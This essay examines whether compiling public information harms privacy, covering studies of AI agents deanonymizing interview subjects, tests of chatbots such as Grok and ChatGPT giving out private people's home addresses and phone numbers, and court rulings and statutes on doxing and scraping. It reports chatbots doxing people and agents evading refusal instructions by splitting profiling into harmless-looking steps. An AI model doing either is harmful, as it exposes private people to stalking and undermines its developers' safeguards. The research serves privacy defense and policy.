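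In a follow-up, 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds let the agent profile them and checked the results. It found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers judged 92 percent of them accurate. The agent combined one volunteer's posts about cafes near work, weekend posts from another city and reviews of expensive restaurants. From these it inferred the person's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed the conclusions and was deeply shocked, although each post had seemed harmless.

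This is the kind of exposure Nissenbaum described with the man in the blue polo shirt. It also fits Calo's account of subjective harm, because the volunteer was distressed to discover what a stranger could learn. But the volunteer had agreed to the test, and nobody used the profile against them. The experiment measures how easily someone could get the means to cause harm, but not how often people would use them.

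Chen and colleagues also asked 60 people how invasive it would be for a stranger to learn different kinds of information about them. Respondents rated facts pieced together from several sources as more invasive than facts inferred from one source, which they rated as more invasive than facts stated openly. But they disagreed about whether looking into public information violates privacy at all, with answers ranging from no invasion to a severe one. People seem to share the intuition that combining facts is worse than finding them but disagree about whether combining them breaks a rule, much as philosophers do in their dispute over waiver.

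### How much comes from training and how much from search

If models identify people from memory, the comparison with doxing is a reason to keep personal data out of training sets, but removing that data would accomplish little if they rely on search. Lermen and colleagues could not determine how much their results depended on each. They suspect that most training sets include Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn. They also note that their systems did better when the model reasoned for longer, so memory can't fully explain the results.

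Chen and colleagues ran several models with and without web search. Without search, GPT-4o made about four claims per person, and none were accurate. With search, it made nearly eight, and 71 percent were accurate. The other models they tested without search either refused most requests or got almost everything wrong, so the models produced almost no accurate information about these people from memory.

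*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) makes the most careful comparison and attributes a larger role to memory. Wen and Li began with all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had released without names, of which Lermen and colleagues had used only a few. In a first pass, a model gave confident answers for 124 interviews, but 60 of those answers pointed to the published interviews instead of a person. Wen and Li therefore ran the promising cases up to four times. They counted a match as verified if at least three runs produced the same name, at least two of them with high confidence. Forty-three of the 1,250 interviews (3.4 percent) passed. A system that made the same mistake every time would also pass, so the test shows that the answers are repeatable but doesn't confirm anyone's identity.

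To create a test with known answers, Wen and Li had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had answered questions about themselves in public Reddit sessions and linked to their own web pages. The interviews left out names and described employers and publications only indirectly. Human judges could not tell the interviews from genuine ones. Each of 15 combinations of model and settings then tried to identify the people described.

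The best five set-ups named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of the interviews, taking an average of 41 to 258 seconds per interview. Wen and Li report computing time and the amount of text processed, but not a price. Only 18 to 45 percent of all the names given by the six strongest set-ups were correct. When Wen and Li counted only the names that a model had marked as high-confidence, 89 to 97 percent were correct. A user can therefore discard most of the errors without extra work, though the labels aren't equally reliable for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's names were correct 97 percent of the time when labelled very high confidence and 44 percent of the time when labelled high confidence.

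Four of the models took the test both with and without search. Without search, the three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, named 15 to 28 percent of the people, and GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and smaller model, named 2.8 percent. Search improved the results of all four. The table shows how often two of the open-weight models gave a name with high confidence. Those names were right more than 90 percent of the time, with or without search.

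| Model | Interviews with a confident name, without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 39% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 6% | 35% |

Wen and Li also checked whether the correct name appeared first in the model's searches or in the results. In 22 percent of the interviews, Kimi K3 searched for the correct name before any search had returned a page containing it, apparently to confirm a guess from memory. In another 19 percent, the name appeared in the search results first. When Wen and Li repeated these interviews without search, the model still got 81 percent of the first group right but only 25 percent of the second. The Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest setting found the name through search three to five times as often as they confirmed a guess.

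Much of the difference between the two studies' results probably comes from whom they studied. Wen and Li studied people who had held public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, and such people tend to be well known. Their sample included 128 journalists, 121 filmmakers and 101 founders or chief executives. Many pages mention people like these, and models retain facts that recur in their training data. The search tool excluded results from the forum where the sessions took place, but the models may have trained on those posts. Chen's subjects were researchers who had recently written a conference paper, and Chen used older models.

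The comparison with doxing therefore applies to training data mainly when the person already has a large public presence. Those people have the least practical obscurity to lose, though a well-known person can still have a secret pseudonym. For someone mentioned on only a few obscure pages, the danger comes almost entirely from search. Removing that person's details from a training set would leave the pages online. Wen and Li found that the models identified the person 91 percent of the time once a search result contained the right name.

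Training still matters because it gives a model the general ability to recognize that a hook turn suggests Melbourne. Developers couldn't remove this ability by deleting personal information, because the knowledge behind it isn't about anyone in particular.

All three studies probably overstate the risk to a careful person, because they needed subjects who had revealed their identities. The model that wrote Wen and Li's artificial interviews also had instructions to include as many of the person's attributes as it naturally could, which helps explain why systems identified so many more people from those interviews than from the real ones. Success also varied by occupation. The average set-up confidently identified 51 percent of professors but only 6 percent of actors, whose film credits overlap with their castmates'. None of these figures measures the chance that a stranger could identify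 an ordinary internet user.

However, such results go out of date quickly. On a sample of 143 artificial interviews that at least one set-up had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, named 42 percent of the people using search, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95 percent.

### Hiding details and instructing models to refuse

Wen and Li used the same 143 interviews to test protections. With no protection, the set-ups named the right person 75 percent of the time on average. Software that masks names of people, places and organizations reduced this to 62 percent, and at least one set-up still succeeded on 85 percent of the interviews. The clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's job together with a project and a span of years. Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced the average further, to 34 percent, but made the interviews inaccurate.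 Some models detected the contradictions and treated them as errors in the transcript.

Instructing the models not to identify anyone brought the average down to 22 percent, the lowest of any method. The instruction affected what the models wrote more than what they looked up. Of the answers that withheld a name, 37 percent came after the model had retrieved the right one, and 58 percent still described the person's distinguishing details. A reader might need only one more search to identify the person. By Douglas's standard, such an answer releases no name, but it can remove most of the obscurity that protected the person.

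Chen and colleagues got a worse result when they told models to refuse tasks that threatened privacy. Their agent divided the work into small steps, and the instruction stopped almost none of them. Summarizing a page or checking whether it concerns the right person looks harmless on its own. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting misuse for the same reason. The aggregation argument applies to requests as well as facts, because tasks that each look harmless can add up to one that a company would have refused. A company can look for suspicious patterns across a user's requests, but it can't do this for an open-weight model running on someone else's computer.

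### Asking chatbots for private people's details

A stalker is more likely to ask an ordinary chatbot than to build an agent. In December 2025, Futurism published a test of the free web version of Grok on 33 private people. Dupré reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that Grok returned 10 correct current home addresses, 7 outdated home addresses and 4 correct work addresses. In a dozen cases it gave details of other people, often in a list of those with similar names. It declined only once. The reporters asked only for an address, but Grok also gave phone numbers, email addresses, and the names and addresses of relatives.

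Dupré acknowledges that much of this information is already in online databases, but describes those sites as crowded and hard to use. Grok seemed able to check their contents against social media, workplace pages and school records. This saves real effort, though less than it would if brokers had not already compiled the records. Wrong matches also matter, because more than a third of the requests produced details of somebody else, and a violent person might go to any address on the list.

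ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined comparable requests from Futurism, citing privacy. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, found that these three and Meta AI also refused to provide "someone's home address". But when Sherman asked where else to find one, ChatGPT described the kinds of sources that might have it, and Gemini named particular services. Sherman didn't give a real person's name, so the question tested what the chatbots say about such requests more than what they would do if given one.

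A later test had nearly the opposite result. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) describes asking five chatbots for the author's own phone number in May 2026. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused. ChatGPT gave a number and an address that had been correct for years but were now out of date. Both apparently came from a copy of a public records request that Novak had sent to a government agency in 2016. Asked for another number, ChatGPT gave one belonging to a different Matt Novak. One journalist's experience can't show that Grok had become safer or ChatGPT less safe, but it does show that a chatbot that refuses in one test may not refuse in the next.

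Novak's old address is a good example of practical obscurity. It was in a public document that hardly anyone would have thought to open, but a stranger could get it by asking an AI system a question. Because the file was so obscure, the system probably found the details by searching rather than from its training data, though the test doesn't prove this.

Chatbots can also cause trouble for people nobody was looking for. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no*, reports that Gemini and ChatGPT mistakenly gave out the phone number of a man named Fernando as a contact for businesses such as cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies. He received at least eight calls or messages from their customers between August and October 2026. Novak mentions a similar case from an MIT Technology Review article by Eileen Guo, in which a software developer in Israel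 began receiving customer service calls because of Gemini. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026) describes continuing research on how people can use chatbots to find personal information, which may provide better evidence than single cases.

Fernando's callers meant no harm and weren't looking for him. His case resembles unintentional doxing in Anderson and Wood's broader sense, except that the harm came from a false connection. The systems linked his real number to real businesses that had nothing to do with it.

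### What the companies' rules cover

xAI's terms of service prohibit using Grok to violate a person's privacy. But according to Dupré, the safety document that xAI published for the model did not list requests for personal information among the harmful requests that its filters should reject. A rule for users does little if the product carries out the prohibited request, particularly since a stalker has no reason to obey the terms.

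OpenAI says it trains its models to decline requests for private information, and ChatGPT told Sherman that helping to find a private person's precise address would violate their privacy and could put them at risk. Anthropic's Claude also refused, saying it would be sharing private information without the person's consent. Both refusals treat an address as private even though it may be in a public register, which conflicts with the defense by Samaritans and the OkCupid researchers that the data was already public.

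A rule against giving out addresses is easier to apply than a rule against compiling facts, because addresses are a recognizable kind of information. A rule against compiling has to cover facts that are harmless one at a time, such as a workplace, a gym and a favorite cafe, and a company may not be able to tell from any single answer that someone is piecing together a person's routine. Sherman also argues that data brokers are themselves to blame for selling addresses, and that AI companies help them by lobbying for a broad right to scrape public records.

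### Legitimate uses

A ban on all searches about individuals would block much useful work. A journalist may need to connect company records and old news stories to show who controls a fraudulent business. A bank may compare an applicant's details with public records to detect a false identity. Both combine public facts about people who would often prefer that those facts not be combined. Douglas's public-interest test can justify the journalist's work.

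Errors matter in these cases too. A journalist can confirm an agent's answer before publishing it, but a bank that automatically rejects applicants based on a profile in which 7 percent of the facts are wrong may refuse loans to people the system has confused with someone else.

Organizations could use this research to find identifying phrases in interviews before publishing them. Wen and Li recorded which phrases led systems to the right person and used them to train a small model to find such phrases in other interviews. Deleting the phrases it marked, less than 3 percent of the text, reduced the systems' average success rate from 75 to 35 percent, far more than masking names did.

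People can also use an agent to find out what a stranger could learn about them. When Chen's volunteers saw their profiles, 75 percent found information that somebody had published without their consent. The researchers helped some of them ask the original publishers to remove material, and the publishers did. But a chatbot that refuses all requests for personal details prevents this use. Grok recognized that Novak was asking about his own phone number and still declined to give it. To allow such requests safely, a company would have to verify who was asking, which would mean collecting more personal information.

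## How courts and legislatures treat compiled public information

Courts and legislatures often have to decide whether someone may restrict information that is already public. They have been most willing to accept the aggregation argument when a government holds the compilation, or when a product organizes facts around a person's name or face. American courts have resisted it when a private speaker publishes true facts obtained lawfully. Rulings show how judges weighed the claim of harm against free speech and open government, but they can't prove that a compilation harms anyone.

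### The FBI's file on Charles Medico

The leading American decision arose after a CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the "rap sheets" of four members of the Medico family. Pennsylvania's crime commission had described the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organized crime, and the company had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonments, and the FBI kept them on more than 24 million people. The FBI released three of the files after their subjects died but refused to release Charles Medico's.

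The journalists sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records but exempts law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to cause an "unwarranted" invasion of privacy. They asked only for matters of public record, and an appeals court agreed that Medico's privacy interest in those was minimal at best. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989).

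The Court reasoned that privacy includes control over information about oneself. Because people disclose almost every fact about themselves to someone at some time, it concluded that they must keep some interest in what happens to those facts afterwards. It also reasoned that nobody would have needed FOIA to get the contents of a rap sheet if they had been freely available. In 47 states the public could not freely obtain a summary of someone's criminal history, even though the individual events in it were public. The Court saw "a vast difference" between records scattered across courthouses and police stations around the country and a computerized summary in one place. It also found that Congress had recognized a compilation's power to affect privacy, which "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within".

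Most of the Court's argument concerned how hard the records were to find, though that phrase suggests that a compilation reveals something new. A rap sheet contains no inferences about its subject, but it saves the reader a search that few people would make. The decision is therefore better authority for practical obscurity than for harm from inference.

There was also little public interest in disclosure to weigh against Medico's privacy. The Court held that FOIA exists to show what the government is doing, and that his arrests, if he had any, would reveal nothing about how the congressman or the Defense Department had behaved. It therefore made a general rule against releasing private citizens' rap sheets to third parties. Two justices agreed with the result but not the rule, giving the example of a candidate for Congress who could hardly claim privacy over a five-year-old conviction for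 tax fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) called the outcome a "strikingly broad victory" for the government.

The ruling was broad, but it applied only to FOIA. The Court noted that the meaning of privacy in that statute is a separate question from whether someone can sue for invasion of privacy or has a constitutional right to it. The government could withhold its own compilation of Medico's record, but the ruling gave Medico no power to stop a reporter or anyone else from visiting every courthouse in Pennsylvania, assembling the record and publishing it.

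### Adding up lawful observations

A similar argument has arisen over police surveillance. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the police generally need a warrant to search. Watching somebody on a public street has traditionally not counted as a search. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), however, a federal appeals court in Washington held that the police had conducted a search by tracking Antoine Jones's car by satellite for 28 days. Anyone could have seen each trip, but there was almost no chance that one stranger would see them all. The judges also thought that the whole month of trips revealed things no single trip did. They observed that a visit to a gynecologist reveals little about a woman, but that a visit to a baby supply store a few weeks later suggests that she is pregnant. Lawyers call this reasoning the mosaic theory.

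The legal scholar Orin Kerr made the best-known objection in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). Courts had always examined police conduct step by step, and if no step was a search, there was no search. Kerr warned that if judges added the steps together, they could not consistently decide how long surveillance must last, whether to count camera footage together with phone records, or which evidence to exclude. For example, if tracking became a search on its 28th day, the previous 27 days of lawful tracking would retroactively become part of a search. The objection resembles Mainz's Inference Principle, which holds that legitimate steps can lead only to a legitimate result.

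But other areas of law treat individually lawful acts as unlawful in combination. Someone may stand on a sidewalk or send a letter, but doing both every day to the same frightened person can amount to stalking. This rebuts the claim that lawful steps can never add up to a wrong, but it doesn't resolve the more practical part of Kerr's objection, which is that an officer can't tell where the limit is.

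A legislature could set the limit. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin proposed a statute under which the police would need reasonable suspicion to track someone in public for more than 20 minutes, and probable cause, a higher standard, for more than 48 hours. These figures are somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but officers would know them in advance. Courts have more trouble setting such limits. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), the highest court in Massachusetts accepted that tracking a driver with enough license plate cameras could count as a search. It held that cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod were too few, but didn't say how many would be enough.

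The US Supreme Court has never fully adopted the mosaic theory. In 2012, it ruled for Jones because the police had attached a device to his car, though five justices suggested in separate opinions that long-term tracking might itself be a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that obtaining a week of location records from a phone company was a search, but did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be one.

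In June 2026, the Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining just a few hours of location data is also a search (NC Criminal Law, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, the police had ordered Google to identify phones that were near the scene. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Court found an intrusion "even though for only a limited time, and from a third-party tech company". The police will generally need a warrant for such data (Bomboy, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*, 2026).

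*Chatrie* protects people more than the mosaic theory would, but it relies less on aggregation. If obtaining even a few hours of phone records is a search, no judge has to decide on which day lawful tracking became one, so Kerr's objection doesn't apply. For the same reason, the decision doesn't settle whether a month of footage from ordinary street cameras adds up to a search. The Fourth Amendment also restricts only the government, so a stalker who follows someone for a month doesn't violate it.

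### Doxing statutes

Several legislatures have made private doxing an offense or a ground for a lawsuit. The table shows, for six laws, whether each protects information that is already public and what the publisher must have intended.

| Place | Conduct covered | Protects information already public? | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong (2021) | Disclosing personal data without consent | Yes | Intent to cause harm such as harassment, or recklessness about it |
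| Netherlands (2024) | Obtaining or spreading identifying data | Yes | Purpose of frightening someone, causing serious nuisance or seriously hindering their work |
| Australia (2024) | Publishing personal data online in a way reasonable people would consider menacing or harassing | Yes | No purpose of causing harm |
| California | Publishing identifying information electronically without consent | Yes | Intent to make someone fear for their safety, and the purpose of prompting others to harass or injure them |
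| New Jersey (2020) | Continuing to disclose a protected official's home address or phone number after a written request to stop | Yes for addresses, no for published phone numbers | None for ordinary damages |
| West Virginia (2021) | Disclosing a protected official's home address or phone number where a reasonable person would expect harassment or danger | Yes for addresses, no for published phone numbers | None |

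None of these laws lets a doxer escape liability just by showing that the victim's address was in a public register, so they reject the defense that Samaritans and the OkCupid researchers relied on. But they don't adopt the strict form of the aggregation argument, because publishing a single address can be enough for liability and none of them requires the doxer to have combined anything. Most of them distinguish a dox from a directory by the publisher's purpose or by how a reasonable person would react to the publication.

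The Dutch law comes closest to punishing compilation itself, because it covers anyone who obtains a person's details in order to frighten them, even without publishing anything. A prosecutor might use evidence like Boelter's notebooks. The law avoids Mainz's objection to policing thoughts, because looking up someone's address is an action and the prosecutor must also prove its purpose.

Requiring a hostile purpose protects journalists and people who share an address by accident. But it excludes most commercial compilers, since a people-search company that sells a stalker an address for a few dollars usually doesn't care what he does with it. Hong Kong's recklessness standard also covers publishers who know of the danger and ignore it. Its breadth has worried critics. The government introduced the offense after protesters and their opponents doxed each other and police officers in 2019. The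 privacy commissioner can order websites to remove posts, and in a place where the authorities punish dissent, officials could use that power against people who name them to criticize them.

### The free-speech objection

In *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy* (2000), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh objected that a right to control information about yourself is a right to have the government stop other people from speaking about you. He accepted that people can enforce promises of confidentiality, but thought that judges who allowed a broader right would find it hard to refuse other restrictions on speech that somebody finds harmful. Compilers can rely on this argument as much as newspapers can, because it applies to true statements whether or not someone has combined them.

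In *Publius v. Boyer-Vine* (2017), a federal judge held that a California law against posting officials' addresses probably violated a blogger's freedom of speech. The blogger had gathered the home addresses of legislators who voted for gun control from public websites and posted them to protest the state's database of gun purchasers. The judge ruled for the blogger partly because the list was itself a political protest about keeping lists. Douglas would still call it targeting doxing and condemn it. A legislator whose address appeared on a list titled with the word "tyrants" had good reason to be afraid, as the doctors on the Nuremberg Files did.

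New Jersey's Daniel's Law has become the main test of the objection. In 2020 a lawyer with a grievance found federal judge Esther Salas's home address online and went there to kill her. He shot her son Daniel dead and critically wounded her husband. The state responded with a law covering current and former judges, prosecutors, police officers and child-protection investigators, and family members who live with them. According to the Third Circuit's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2025), a protected person can send a company written notice to stop disclosing their home address or unpublished phone number. A company that hasn't stopped after ten business days owes at least $1,000 for each violation.

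About 19,000 people sent such notices through a service called Atlas and transferred their right to sue to it. Atlas sued dozens of data brokers, property websites and marketing companies, and keeps 35 percent of anything it recovers. A company that ignored all 19,000 notices would owe at least $19 million. The companies replied that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

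In 2024, Judge Harvey Bartle upheld the law in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey. He first rejected Atlas's argument that an address is only data. A census table might be only data, but the companies were telling the public that a particular police officer lives at a particular house. The information was therefore speech because it connected a name to a place, which is the same connection that Douglas says turns information into a dox.

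Bartle then treated Daniel's Law as a privacy statute and applied a test from earlier cases about newspapers that had named rape victims and juvenile offenders. He found that officials' home addresses are not a matter of public significance and that protecting the officials' lives is an interest of the highest order. The companies objected that the same addresses remained in property records and voter lists. Bartle cited the passage in *Reporters Committee* that distinguishes scattered files from a single summary, and held that leaving those records open did not make the law pointless.

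Bartle accepts that ease of access matters in itself, and he applies the Supreme Court's 1989 reasoning to private companies. But the Court used that reasoning to decide what the government must disclose, and set aside the question of what private people may say. The reasoning supports Bartle's factual point that a determined search differs from a quick one, but it does much less to show that a state may punish a speaker who makes the search quicker. FIRE's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC*, a case page from an American free-speech organization, stresses that the law can stop someone from sharing an address that remains in public records.

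The hardest case for the law involved a journalist, Charles Kratovil. He learned through a lawful records request that the police director of New Brunswick was registered to vote in Cape May, about two hours' drive away, and wanted to write about whether the director was doing his job properly. In June 2025 the New Jersey Supreme Court rejected his challenge to the law in *Charles Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* (2025). Contrary to Bartle's general finding, where an official lives can matter to the public. But readers needed only the name of the town to understand the story, so a rule against printing the street and number did little to limit Kratovil's reporting.

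A court struck down West Virginia's version of Daniel's Law, which let officials sue for damages without first asking the publisher to remove anything. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Strikes Down W.Va. "Doxing" Law Banning Publishing Home Addresses* (2025) reproduces much of the ruling by Judge Michael Urbanski. He applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires a restriction on the content of speech to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Urbanski accepted that protecting officials was a compelling interest, but West Virginia could have restricted less speech by requiring notice before a lawsuit, as a federal law and the laws of at least nine states, including New Jersey, did. A website listing people nationwide also had no practical way to work out which of them had ever been a police officer in West Virginia.

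Urbanski rejected the argument that people-search sites deserve less protection because they publish addresses for profit, since newspapers do the same. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, affirmed the decision on October 27, 2026 (Smalley, 2026, *Court strikes down West Virginia law barring disclosure of public officials’ personal data*). The Reporters Committee, which had sought Medico's file, had urged the court to affirm. The statute had no exemption for news reporting (RCFP, 2026, *Jackson v. Thomson Reuters America Corporation*).

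New Jersey's notice requirement makes Daniel's Law easier to defend, but the law is now in difficulty because it may not require proof of fault, and the Supreme Court has been suspicious of laws that punish speech without such proof. Bartle avoided this problem by reading the law to require negligence. Otherwise, he pointed out, a company that missed the deadline because of a hurricane could owe damages. The Third Circuit, which is hearing the companies' appeal, asked the state's highest court whether he had read the law correctly. The Third Circuit suggested that the law might not discourage much other speech, because an address is easy to recognize, but worried that companies with only ten days to comply might remove more than they had to.

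In August 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court held in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* that ordinary damages under Daniel's Law require no proof of fault. The legislature had added a "reasonable person" standard in 2020 and deleted it in 2022. The justices left the law's constitutionality to the Third Circuit. Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* reports that First Amendment specialists thought the ruling had probably doomed the law. Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal* reports that the Third Circuit has since refused to pause the exchange of evidence while it considers the question. It had still not ruled when the Fourth Circuit struck down West Virginia's law.

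If courts strike down Daniel's Law because it lacks a fault requirement, New Jersey could restore the language it deleted, and the ruling would have little bearing on the argument about aggregation. The Third Circuit would reject that argument much more directly if it held that a company may keep publishing a judge's address, after she has asked it to stop, because the address is also in a county register.

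### Public information in privacy statutes

Most American states with general privacy laws exempt "publicly available information". In California, the exemption covers government records and any information that a business reasonably believes the person or widely distributed media lawfully made available to the general public. A company could collect a woman's address from a property register, her workplace from a staff page and her class schedule from her own website, and each fact might be exempt. Because the exemption applies to each fact separately, the law may never address what the facts reveal together.

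California has limited its exemption for public information when a business infers something new from it. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that an inference used to build a profile of a consumer is personal information, even if the business drew it from public facts, so the consumer can ask to see it. Under this interpretation, Tim's prediction of how Jones votes would be covered if Tim ran a large enough business, though the make of Jones's truck might not be. A 2024 amendment adds that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it, but public information is still exempt.

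The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identifiable person even if it is public. Anyone who collects it for more than purely private purposes needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights don't outweigh. They must usually tell the person, who can object. The GDPR does relax some rules for public information, such as its ban on using sensitive data, like data about health or religion, if the person has "manifestly" made it public.

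European judges have also upheld restrictions on compiling records that anyone may read. In Finland, people can go to a tax office and look up what others earn. In 2002 a magazine published the incomes of 1.2 million people, and a related company began sending individual figures by text message. The Finnish authorities banned publication on that scale. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found that the ban did not violate freedom of expression. It reasoned that a public interest in access to tax records does not imply a public interest in distributing them in bulk without analysis. That court would have rejected FIRE's objection to Daniel's Law, that the same facts remain in public records.

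The EU's Court of Justice went further in *Google Spain* (2014). In 1998 a newspaper had printed two notices about an auction of Mario Costeja González's property to recover social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. The court held that searching for a name gives users a structured overview of a person, and lets them form a "more or less detailed profile" from facts they could otherwise have connected only with great difficulty. It ruled that Google could therefore be required to remove the links from searches for his name, even though the newspaper had published the notices lawfully and could leave them online.

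Google Spain (2014) is the clearest example of a court accepting that aggregation can cause harm. A man objected that searches for his name returned old newspaper notices about an auction of his property, and the EU's Court of Justice found that the list of results intruded on his privacy separately from the notices themselves. The remedy removes the links from searches for a person's name but leaves the source online, so someone who searches for the auction can still find the notices. Links about a public figure may stay if the person's past matters enough to the public. The reasoning extends naturally to a chatbot that answers questions about a named person.

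### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copied more than 30 billion public photographs from the web and converted each face into a numerical template. A client such as a police force can upload a picture of a stranger and receive matching photographs with links to where they appeared. A photograph of an unnamed woman in a crowd may lead to her name, employer and friends.

Data protection authorities in Italy, France and Greece each fined Clearview 20 million euros in 2022, rejecting its defense that it used only public images. The Dutch authority fined it another 30.5 million in 2024. The authorities held that people who appear in a photograph online have no reason to expect a company to make their faces searchable. Collecting the fines has been difficult because Clearview has no office in the EU. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that build face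 recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping.

In the United States, a narrower law led to a partly similar result. Illinois requires companies to get consent before taking someone's faceprint, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to stop selling most private businesses nationwide access to its database. Because the Illinois law regulates faceprints rather than photographs, it didn't matter that the photographs were public.

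In 2025 a judge in Alberta, Canada, upheld an order requiring Clearview to stop collecting images of people in the province. But he also held that Alberta's requirement of consent for using public web pages was unconstitutionally broad, because it would equally restrict ordinary search engines. His decision suggests that a law can treat face matching as harmful without treating all scraping that way. The Clearview cases are strong evidence that regulators accept that identifying people can harm them, but weaker evidence about language models, because Clearview built its database specifically to identify people.

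### Training under EU law

In a December 2024 opinion on AI training, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, concluded that a model can contain personal data even though it consists only of parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people it was trained on, or obtain such data by querying it, is insignificant. Authorities must judge this case by case. VaultGemma would have a much better chance of passing this test than Pythia-6.9b, which would have difficulty.

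The Board also accepted that developers can sometimes rely on legitimate interest instead of consent. They must identify a lawful and specific interest, show that they need the personal data to pursue it, and weigh it against the interests of the people described. In that last step, authorities should treat the data's public availability as only one factor, alongside where the data came from, whether people knew it was online and whether they could have expected this use. Precautions such as leaving out certain websites can make the developer's interest outweigh theirs. Training a model unlawfully may also make it unlawful to use, unless the finished model is anonymous.

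A German court, the higher regional court in Cologne, applied similar reasoning in May 2025 when it refused a consumer group's urgent request to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. It refused partly because Meta had removed some identifiers and let users object. The court also considered an EU rule that forbids the largest platforms to combine a user's data from different services without consent. The judges thought Meta was not combining data in that sense, because putting posts from both services into one training set doesn't link the posts of any particular person. This difference between pooling many people's data and compiling a dossier on one person is also the main weakness in comparing training with doxing. Because the ruling was provisional, it doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

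In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say explicitly that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. As drafted, the amendment would keep the balancing test and give people an unconditional right to object. It would also allow small amounts of sensitive data to remain in a training set if the developer tried to avoid collecting it and removed any it found, unless removal took disproportionate effort. The amendment would make scraping legally safer for developers without creating an American-style exemption, because public data would still be personal data.

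The right to object is of limited use to someone who doesn't know that a page about them exists. The person whose résumé turned up in CommonPool, for example, would have to learn that it was there and then find each company that had used the dataset.

### Whether public data should be free to scrape

Solove and Hartzog argue in *The Great Scrape* that scrapers have escaped privacy law largely by acting as if anything public were free to take. In their view, bulk scraping conflicts with nearly every principle behind privacy laws. Scrapers take people's data without notice or consent, use it for a new purpose, collect more than they need and often pass copies to others. Solove and Hartzog would still allow some scraping, because search engines, archives and researchers depend on it, but they want the law to stop treating public availability as a complete excuse.

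Most of these complaints, like the others about consent, don't depend on anyone combining facts about a person. Aggregation is relevant because of scale, since a rule that did little damage when only people read the pages now lets a company copy billions of them.

Hong and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their audit. They propose rethinking what counts as "publicly available" so that the term actually limits AI built by indiscriminate scraping. A legislature could do this by exempting only what people knowingly made public for general use, or by exempting reading a page but not copying the whole web. The first resembles Rumbold and Wilson's theory and has the same difficulty, since a scraper can't tell what a stranger meant to reveal. The second is easier to apply but would also deny the exemption to the Internet Archive.

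Defenders of scraping have a strong argument against requiring permission from everyone whose data is collected. No one can ask everybody named on a billion pages, so the rule would favor companies that already hold people's data, such as Meta and Google, and small developers, academics and journalists would fall behind in training models. A federal appeals court raised a related concern in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), warning that letting platforms decide who may collect public data could create "information monopolies". LinkedIn had tried to stop hiQ, a small company, from scraping its public profiles. LinkedIn later won because hiQ had broken its user agreement, so scraping a public page may still breach a contract.

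On this view, the law should regulate what companies do with public data but not the copying itself. That is persuasive for training but, like Bambauer's case for open data, it gives little support to a product that returns a stranger's home address. Solove and Hartzog could answer that regulators rarely see what happens to a dataset once thousands of people have downloaded it, so collection may be the last point at which they can intervene. This answer is strongest for published datasets and matters less for live search, because a search company is easy to find and can change what its product returns.

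### Files that nobody has read

Courts have also had to decide whether a compilation harms someone before anybody uses it. The credit bureau TransUnion compared only its customers' first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and marked thousands of innocent people's files as possible matches. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered claims by 8,185 of them. It let 1,853 people sue for damages over the misleading alerts because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because the Court compared a false label in a file that nobody had read to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer and held that it was not a concrete injury.

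This is close to Calo's position that a mere risk of misuse is not yet a privacy harm. The decision is about who can sue in federal court, so a state could still forbid such files or let a regulator fine the company. But it makes American law unlikely to recognize the broadest claim about aggregation, that people lose something when a stranger merely holds a profile of them.

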